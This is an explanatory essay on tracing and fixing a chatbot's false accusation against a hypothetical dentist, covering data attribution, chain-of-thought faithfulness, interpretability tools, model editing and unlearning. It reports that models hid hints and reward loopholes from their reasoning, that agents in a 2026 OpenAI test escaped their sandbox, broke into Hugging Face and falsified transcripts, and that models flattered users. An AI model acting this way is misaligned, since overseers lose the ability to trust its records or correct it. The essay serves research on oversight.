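Attribution is more useful when many examples affect a model in the same way and the provider can remove them together. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. They scored the examples, filtered the data by score and retrained the model. The bad behavior became much stronger or much weaker depending on which examples they removed.

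The scores worked best on the model that had produced them. A simpler method, rating how harmful each example was without looking inside the model, also identified important examples. A provider may therefore be able to find a bad batch just by inspecting the data, as OpenAI did when it searched its fine-tuning examples for goblins.

Influence scores are better suited to fine-tuning data because the datasets are small enough for the provider to check the scores by removing a suspicious batch and retraining the model. The scores need this check because they can be unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the real effect of changing the data.

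Tracing is harder with reinforcement learning. The model trains on its own answers, so there is no fixed dataset to search, and removing one example can change the ones that come after it, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out. The fault may also lie in the reward signal, as it seems to have when GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

A provider investigating Orrowby's complaint would therefore do better to collect several hundred of the model's false accusations against different people and look for what they have in common. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a suitable technique, which scores each training document by how closely its gradient matches those of a set of target examples. The provider might find that one large archive of court reports makes such accusations more likely. It could then use less of that archive to train its next model, but that model would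 be less able to answer questions about real convictions.

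## Can anyone find the reason inside the model?

To explain how the network gets from Ada Orrowby's name to a 10% chance of "convicted", the provider has to find out what the network computed while it was answering. Even a perfect list of influential documents would not show this. The provider can ask the model, read the notes that many models write before they answer, or examine the activations.

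### Asking the model

If an engineer asks the chatbot why it called Orrowby a fraudster, it generates new text, as it does for any other question. It might reply that it confused her with someone else. People often explain such mistakes that way, so the model would be likely to give this answer whether or not it was true.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a model giving a false account of its own arithmetic. They traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

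Models have some access to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the network while it processed something else. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, identified the concept about 20% of the time at the most favorable settings.

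Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Orrowby's complaint. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason. The reply depended partly on real internal states, but a planted state could produce a false explanation. An engineer who asks about "convicted" does not know the right answer, so cannot tell an accurate report from an invented one.

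### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. These notes look like better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because the model processes them as it produces the answer. Researchers call the notes faithful if they describe the process that led to the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers often test faithfulness by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the notes mention it.

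Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this design at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In one version, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. In another, the prompt presented the answer as information from unauthorized access to a computer system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and those of DeepSeek R1, an openly available Chinese model, in 39%. Notes that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

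At such rates, a page's absence from the model's notes is weak evidence that the page had no influence. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that a retrieved page led to the accusation against Orrowby, and the page does not appear in the notes. If real influences appear in the notes 25% of the time and false ones never do, the chance that the page was responsible falls only to 43%.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted loophole that earned a high reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Rewarding a model for its final answers evidently does not teach it to reveal how it reached them.

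*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test without planted hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this for 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it for 0.04% when it wrote notes first. These rates are much lower than Anthropic's, but the test catches only reasoning that ends in a contradiction, so it would miss a model that accused Orrowby every time for the same undisclosed reason.

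Some researchers doubt that such tests measure faithfulness. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that they check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not its internal workings. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason in writing are substantially more faithful than others, but it also cites a study in which apparently faithful written reasoning left out key factors.

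A model may even falsify its notes. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter these transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed more skillful ones.

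The notes may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the notes of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why a single neuron is hard to interpret

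The remaining option is to examine the model's activations, which do not depend on its account of itself. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so an engineer may not find one neuron for "dentist" and another for "fraud". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons.

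A network with two neurons could store three concepts this way. Suppose "dentist" is (1, 0), "fraud" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "Leeds" is (−0.5, −0.87), three directions evenly spaced around a circle. A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean fraud or Leeds, and only the second neuron distinguishes them. If both concepts are present, the values add up to (−1, 0), which matches neither. The arrangement therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. A real network has thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

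Cammarata disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, Cammarata's company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's range) have one main function, sometimes with related secondary ones, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one function. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain Orrowby's sentence, because the engineers would still have to work out how thousands of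 neurons combined to produce it.

### Finding where the accusation arises

Activation patching narrows the search by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In Orrowby's case, the engineers could give the model "Ada Orrowby is a dentist who was" and then the same words with the made-up name Ada Pellworth. Suppose "convicted" has a 10% probability of coming next in the first run and 2% in the second. The engineers save the activations from the Pellworth run, then repeat the Orrowby run, replacing its activations at one word and one layer with the saved ones. If the probability falls toward 2%, the original activations there carried information that made the accusation more likely.

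The table gives invented results. The last column shows how much of the eight-point gap each replacement closes.

| Activations replaced in the Orrowby run | Probability of "convicted" | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Surname, early layer | 2.8% | 90% |
| "dentist", early layer | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| "was", early layer | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| "was", late layer | 2.4% | 95% |

The information that leads to the accusation starts at the surname. Somewhere between the early and late layers, attention moves it to the word "was", from which the model predicts the next token. The shares add up to more than 100% because two of the replacements interrupt the same information at different points.

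Results like these depend on the comparison the engineers choose. Both sentences contain the word "dentist", so the experiment cannot show whether Orrowby's profession contributes to the accusation. To test that, the engineers would have to compare her with a teacher of the same name. Patching also shows where the important information is, but the engineers see only a long list of numbers, with no description of what they represent. They may represent a family name, part of a news story or something people have no word for.

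### Naming the parts and connecting them

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to supply those descriptions. Researchers train it on recorded activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. It approximates each activation x as a sum:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each a is the strength of that feature in this activation. There are many more features than numbers in x. Training penalizes the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once, so almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. If those texts are all reports of criminal trials, researchers might call the feature "court case".

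A list of active features does not show which features caused which others. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on the way from a prompt to an output token. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps.

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to do the work of the model's neurons. The resulting "replacement model" is only approximate, so for each prompt they added "error nodes" that make up the difference from the original. They copied the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.
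2. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the probability of the output.
3. They removed the features and connections that made little difference and grouped related features by hand.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed or strengthened some of these groups and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". The other led from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas.

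To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. In another test, they kept the original prompt but suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

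The researchers report that attribution graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, so accounts as clear as this example are much less common than it might suggest. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph does not explain why the model attended to one word and ignored another. The tests are also not fully independent, because the experimental setup guarantees the predicted effect for some connections. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

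One of the successful cases suggests how a model might defame someone like Orrowby. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. The model therefore answers when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognize. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he had not written. They suspect that his familiar name had suppressed the features for being unable to answer.

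In the previous section's invented example, the training data contained 40 reports about Adam Orrowby, a convicted accountant. Those reports might have made the surname just familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer about Ada. Engineers could test this by suppressing the name features and checking whether the model then declines to answer. Until they do, this is only a hypothesis. The Claude result also comes from one small model released in 2024.

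### Directions for flattery and malice

A provider may only want to know whether a model is in a state that tends to produce flattery, malice or made-up facts. One direction in the model's activations may be enough for that. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call such directions "persona vectors". To find one for flattery, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions not to. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

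The researchers tested these directions on two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families. Adding the direction for malice to the activations made the models suggest unethical acts, and adding the one for hallucination made them invent facts. When fine-tuning moved a model's activations farther along a direction, the model tended to show the corresponding trait more strongly, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A company in OpenAI's position in April 2025 could have used such a measurement as a warning that its update was making GPT-4o more flattering.

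Changing the activations in this way, which researchers call steering, can also reveal misconduct that ordinary tests miss. Henry describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. For some of these directions, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases, while steering with random directions had no such effect. Anthropic interpreted the results to mean that recognizing a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

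These directions are too coarse for investigating an individual complaint. A high reading for hallucination when the model wrote "convicted" would suggest that it was making something up, but would not explain why it produced a crime or named Orrowby.

Simple directions can nevertheless be more useful than elaborate lists of features. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect. A detector based on one autoencoder feature did poorly even on the examples used to build it. A detector based on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team gave further research on sparse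 autoencoders a lower priority but did not call them useless.

By December 2025, the same team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and turned to practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders remain in use elsewhere, and a June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as a valuable tool.

Companies now use probes in their products. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses them to detect requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But a probe must be trained on examples of what it should detect, so a provider can build one for a known type of misuse much more easily than for a false statement about a dentist that nobody anticipated.

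### Turning activations into text

Newer tools do not need a list of concepts in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train models to translate activations into ordinary language. They start with two copies of the model they are studying. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from this description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the descriptions have to preserve as much information as possible.

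Anthropic has used these translations to check its models before release. In one test, Claude could take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the translations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations that users had allowed the company to use for training. The translations also helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages.

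In a more demanding test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator with the translations but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the translations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The translations clearly helped, but the investigator still failed in most attempts, and the cause of a single unusual sentence may be harder to find than a motive that shaped much of the model's behavior.

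The translations may also be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. One translation referred to the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the conversation. Researchers can check a claim about the text against the transcript, but a claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

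Suppose that the translation for the activations just before "convicted" mentions an accountant called Orrowby. The engineers would have a good lead but not yet proof, because the translating model is itself a language model and might have made the accountant up. They could test the lead by suppressing the relevant activations. Translating a whole answer would also take a lot of computation. The tool writes hundreds of tokens per activation, so at 300 tokens each, covering a single layer for a 300-token answer would take 90,000 tokens.

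Another tool, the Jacobian lens, takes less compute and uses one fixed calculation per layer to convert activations into words. Researchers derive each calculation by averaging how small changes at that layer affect the model's later output. Some positions in a text give measurements noisy enough to spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, developed a version that largely discards them. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

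For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a network's activity into text has been more manageable, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team now also investigates why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, which is what a court would want to know in Orrowby's case.

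### What a provider could tell a court about one sentence

If a court asks why the chatbot wrote that Orrowby "was convicted of insurance fraud", the provider first needs to check whether it kept the log and the exact version of the model. If it has both, it can rerun the input and recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. It can't do this without the model. Henry notes that the METR investigators could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident and that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers no longer could either.

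With these records, the provider could truthfully testify about the text the model received, the 10% probability it gave to "convicted" and the random draw that selected the word. If ablation had ruled out the other sources, the provider could add that the accusation came from the weights. Patching experiments might then justify a more specific claim, such as that the model was much more likely to make the accusation after this surname than after another.

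An explanation of the mechanism would be less certain. If an attribution graph happened to work for the sentence, an expert witness might testify that features for a familiar surname had suppressed the features for not knowing, and that reversing this in the model had cut the probability from 10% to 3%. The expert would have to admit that the graph left out most of the computation and that the remaining 3% had some other cause. The testimony would not establish whether engineers could safely remove the mechanism.

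The provider could not present the chatbot's own explanation as fact, or rule out a retrieved page as the cause just because the model's written reasoning did not mention it. Anthropic's researchers write about large language models on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A provider could honestly say this about its model as a whole, but if it had never examined the activations behind the sentence about Orrowby, it could not claim that the reason was impossible to find.

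## Can the fault be cut out once it is found?

Suppose the provider has found the layer that seems to cause the chatbot's mistake about Ada Orrowby. It could then try model editing, changing chosen weights directly to alter one fact or behavior while leaving the rest of the network alone. The fraud accusation is hard to edit because there is no true accusation to replace it with. A wrong date is easier to edit, for example if the chatbot tells users that Orrowby was born in 1957 when she was born in 1975.

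### Rewriting a single fact

The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To decide which layer to change, Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the activations. Then they added random noise to the tokens of the name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one token and one layer.

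On 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single layer at the last token of the name brought back as much as 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the middle layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately.

ROME treats the weights W of one such part as a lookup table. A key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, goes in, and a value Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject, comes out. The edit changes the table so that one key produces a new value:

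W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

1. k\* is the key for "Ada Orrowby". The software averages it over many short random texts that end in her name.
2. v\* is the value that makes the model answer "1975". The software finds it by trial and adjustment, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Ada Orrowby is a", so that she remains a dentist.
3. v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the engineers want and the one the layer now produces.
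4. C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other subjects use.

A toy layer with two-number keys and one-number values shows the arithmetic. Let W be (2, 3) and Orrowby's key be (1, 1), so the layer produces 5. The engineers want 15, which is 10 more. Suppose other subjects use the first position much more than the second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The fraction in the formula is then (0.1, 0.9), and the new weights are (2, 3) + 10 × (0.1, 0.9) = (3, 12). Orrowby's key now gives 15. The new weights also change the layer's output for other keys, including some whose output should stay the same.

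| Text the layer is processing | Key (invented) | Share of the correction it receives | Share it should receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Orrowby | (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Dr. A. Orrowby | (1, 0.8) | 82% | 100% |
| Another dentist | (1, 0) | 10% | 0% |
| Ada Orrowby's name in Hindi script | (0.5, 0) | 5% | 100% |

The formula has no information about which names refer to which people. It doesn't affect the other dentist because that dentist's key differs from Orrowby's, and it doesn't affect Orrowby's Hindi name for the same reason.

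Meng and colleagues tested edits by writing thousands of false facts into models, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer remained more probable than the false one 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact also made the new answer more probable than the old one, but the figure for similar subjects dropped to 10.3%.

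ROME was therefore far more precise than the obvious alternative, but Meng and colleagues describe it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain a model. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. If an edit teaches a model that Orrowby was born in 1975, the model may still leave her out when a user asks for dentists born in 1975.

### What should change with it, and what does

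Correcting Orrowby's birth year in a model should also correct the facts that depend on it. She turned 51 in 2026, not 69, and she can't have qualified as a dentist in 1982. Her profession, her home town and other people's birth years should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for such effects. The test was fairly generous, because it counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy across three editing methods was still only 38% to 66%.

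Models nearly always applied an edit to another name for the same person, but they did much worse on the edit's logical consequences. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of these right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Putting the new fact into the prompt worked better than editing, by an average of 29 points for one version of Meta's LLaMA, but it leaves the old fact in the weights.

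Edits also damage facts they should leave unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, and about 65% of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. Meng and colleagues measured much less damage, probably because they tested similar subjects, while Huang and colleagues tested facts close to the edit, such as an athlete's nationality after an edit to the athlete's team. Correcting Orrowby's birth year may therefore be more likely to damage what the model says about her career than what it says about another dentist.

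Newer models have the same problem when developers update them by fine-tuning. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and linked those that shared a person, place or thing. They trained recent Qwen and Gemma models to accept a false replacement for one fact, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and then asked about facts up to five links away. Of roughly 139,000 answers that had been right, about 36% became wrong. Similar names explained few of these errors. Facts about frequently mentioned things were the most likely to become wrong, and changing them generally caused more errors in other facts. Correcting a false statement about a head of government may therefore be riskier than correcting one about a little-known dentist.

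Corrections often fail to reach other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3.1 8B in English with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to better protect existing knowledge. They calculated the same share as in the toy table. It peaked at about 40% for German and stayed below 8% at every layer for Hindi and Urdu. Even a correction that reaches the second language may do little, because the change that would fix the answer there usually points in a different direction. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, improved transfer by making each edit in both languages. When they entered 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B only in Chinese, 63% of the edits worked in Chinese and 20% in English. When they entered each fact in both languages, 63% worked in Chinese and 73% in English.

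| Question after an edit | Result | Model and method |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | New answer ahead of the old in 99% of cases | GPT-J, ROME (Meng and colleagues) |
| A logical consequence, such as a person's age | 5.5% to 53.8% correct | GPT-J, ROME (Cohen and colleagues) |
| The same question in German | New answer ahead in 90% of cases (English: 97%) | Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit (Verma and colleagues) |
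| The same question in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese | New answer ahead in 54% to 59% of cases | Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit (Verma and colleagues) |

Even the high figures may overstate how well the methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that researchers often test an edit with the same prompt they used to make it. When the test prompt also contained a task instruction, as prompts in real products do, ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 96.7% to 85.1%, and the rate for GRACE, which keeps corrections in a separate memory, fell from 99.6% to 3.6%.

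A provider with millions of users would also need many edits, and these interfere with each other. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from earlier methods. A model was edited to give 2006 as the launch year of an athletics competition. It then answered "Armand" to that question, and "2006" when asked when a television season would come out. The paper's own method checks the edits after each round, discards the block of stored corrections with the most errors and trains a new one. This raised accuracy by 10% to 30%, but it means the provider has to keep checking and replacing corrections permanently.

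### Why the location of a fault is a poor guide

ROME is based on the idea that you can change a fact in a model by finding where it is stored and editing the model there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it. For 652 facts that GPT-J had learned, they measured how strongly causal tracing linked the fact to each of several layers and how well a ROME edit worked at the same layer.

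Tracing results were almost unrelated to how well an edit worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so they usually worked even where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

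Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing was more useful for other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tasks, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from several others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their tests covered only short factual sentences and models of up to 6 billion weights, so other kinds of fault might behave differently.

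The finding also limits what a provider can prove by editing a model. If engineers change layer 6 and the chatbot stops giving the wrong birth year, they have shown that changing that layer can suppress the error, but not that the error came from there.

Better localization does not necessarily solve this. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied a habit rather than a fact. Their models acted as office assistants and often asked needless questions. For example, when a user asked the assistant to send the draft addressed to Sam, it would ask which draft the user meant, even though there was only one. In each of five model families, they found a direction in the activations that controlled whether the assistant asked or acted. Shifting the activations along that direction turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions, while shifting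 them along random directions had almost no effect.

This is about as clear as localization gets. The researchers then tried to make the repair permanent by fine-tuning only the layers around that location, and compared the result with plain fine-tuning on the same corrections. The localized edit worked better in one model family, Qwen, where it met every standard they had set in advance, while plain fine-tuning did too much damage to behavior the model should have kept. In three other families, the localized edit failed in three different ways, and plain fine-tuning did better. In the fifth, Phi-4, the localized edit passed in some runs and failed in others. The rule they had written to predict which method would suit which model failed on the first new family, and a revised rule failed too, so a provider would have to try both methods and compare.

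The same team almost searched the weights for a fault that came from the surrounding software. Their assistants at first repeated questions that users had already answered, which looked like a problem in the weights, but the repetition stopped when the software began to include each assistant's previous question in its input. Plain fine-tuning later created the same fault in the weights of a model that had never had it.

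A map of the network may mislead engineers partly because training changes which parts matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and repeatedly mapped the parts that mattered most for the task. These parts changed considerably during training, even when a model was already good at the task. Engineers who freeze everything outside the original map may therefore freeze parts that the repaired model would have come to use.

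The attention mechanism changed far more than the feed-forward parts. Chen and colleagues link attention to skills and the feed-forward parts to factual knowledge. They argue that localized repairs have looked successful mainly because researchers tried them on facts. If they are right, locating a fault before repairing it is more reliable for a wrong birth year than for a habit such as flattery.

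### Weakening or removing a behavior

Engineers can also choose which weights to edit by comparing good and bad behavior directly. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to two faults, lying on request and giving sexist answers on request.

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that asked the same question, one with an instruction to answer falsely (or in a sexist way) and one with an instruction to answer truthfully (or fairly). They needed only 25 questions for each fault.
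2. They ran the model on both sets and measured how active each input to each layer was.
3. They scored every weight by its size multiplied by the difference in activity. For lying, an input counted as suspicious only if it was more than about 2.7 times as active under the bad instruction.
4. They picked the top 4% of weights in each table of weights and shrank them, set them to zero or reversed their signs, depending on what worked best in trials.

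Across five small models, the edit reduced the average share of sexist answers to such requests from 57.9% to 24.3%. An instruction to be fair reduced it to 30.2% alone and to 11.9% when combined with the edit. The results with both measures varied widely by model, from no sexist answers in the test for Phi-4-mini to 34.5% for OLMo-2.

The edit raised the average share of honest answers on two tests of lying, from 63.0% to 84.9% on one and from 54.5% to 79.4% on the other. The team counted an answer as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly, and left out questions the model got wrong even then. So the edit makes a model more likely to give an answer it already has, but it could not supply Orrowby's birth year or correct the claim that she committed fraud.

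*From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for switching off parts of the network. An operator names a target in words, such as a model's claim about who made it. The software uses the Jacobian lens to find the parts that contribute most to the relevant words, sets their output to zero and questions the model again. In one example, the software switched off the parts that led a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce "Qwen". The model then began to call itself "Alibaba", so the software found and switched off the parts behind that answer too, and the claim disappeared. Finally, to recover lost abilities, the software switches back on any parts it can restore without the claim returning.

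The method removed such claims in all nine runs, on models with up to 31 billion weights, and the claims did not return in answers to questions the team had held back. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted an artificial habit in a model, so they knew where it was. The software found the right region and removed the habit. This is good evidence that targeted removal can work, but the target was narrow and easy to recognize, and the researchers used a finite set of questions to judge when it was gone. A repair can also seem finished too early, because anyone who had searched the answers only for "Qwen" would have stopped after the first cut.

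### Training a model to forget

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material. It usually works by further training with two competing goals, which Chen and colleagues write in a general form that also covers other repairs:

minimize L_target + λ × L_keep

L_target is low when the model responds to the unwanted material as the developers want, for example with "I don't know". L_keep is low when its other answers stay the same. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too small, the training damages unrelated abilities, and if it is too large, the training removes little of the unwanted material. One common version, called gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, adjusting the weights to make that text less probable.

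The ideal test of unlearning would compare the model with one trained from the beginning without the unwanted material. For a large model, that costs as much as the retraining unlearning is supposed to avoid. In practice, researchers ask the model about the material in familiar and unfamiliar ways and check that it still does well on other tasks.

A model can pass both checks and still contain the material. Training that makes an answer less probable can leave the information behind it intact, and Jin and colleagues cite several studies in which the suppressed behavior remained in the model. Further training can bring it back. A provider that relies on unlearning would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it updates the model, and could not honestly say the material has been deleted just because the model has stopped producing it.

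### Keeping the material out from the start

Leaving material out of the training data seems safer than trying to remove it later, because a model can't reproduce a passage it wasn't trained on, except by chance. But a model trained without any text about cyberattacks might still work out some of the techniques, because breaking into software uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

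Exclusion also hurts legitimate users, since defenders need to understand attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic and the company AE Studio presented a way to switch off knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. As Jin and colleagues describe this line of work, developers keep the material but steer training so that the chosen ability ends up in a part of the network set aside for it, which they can later remove. They don't have to search for the ability because they chose its location themselves.

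Both approaches require the developer to name the subject before training. Developers can do this for cyberattacks or dangerous chemistry, but no developer would set aside part of its network for one private individual's criminal record.

### Which harmful outputs contain something to remove?

A fault is most likely to be removable when the model has copied its output from the training data. If a chatbot recites someone's home address or a long passage from a novel, the provider can search the training data for that text, leave it out of the next round of training, and test whether the current model still completes it. The same applies to defamation if the model is repeating one false web page about Orrowby.

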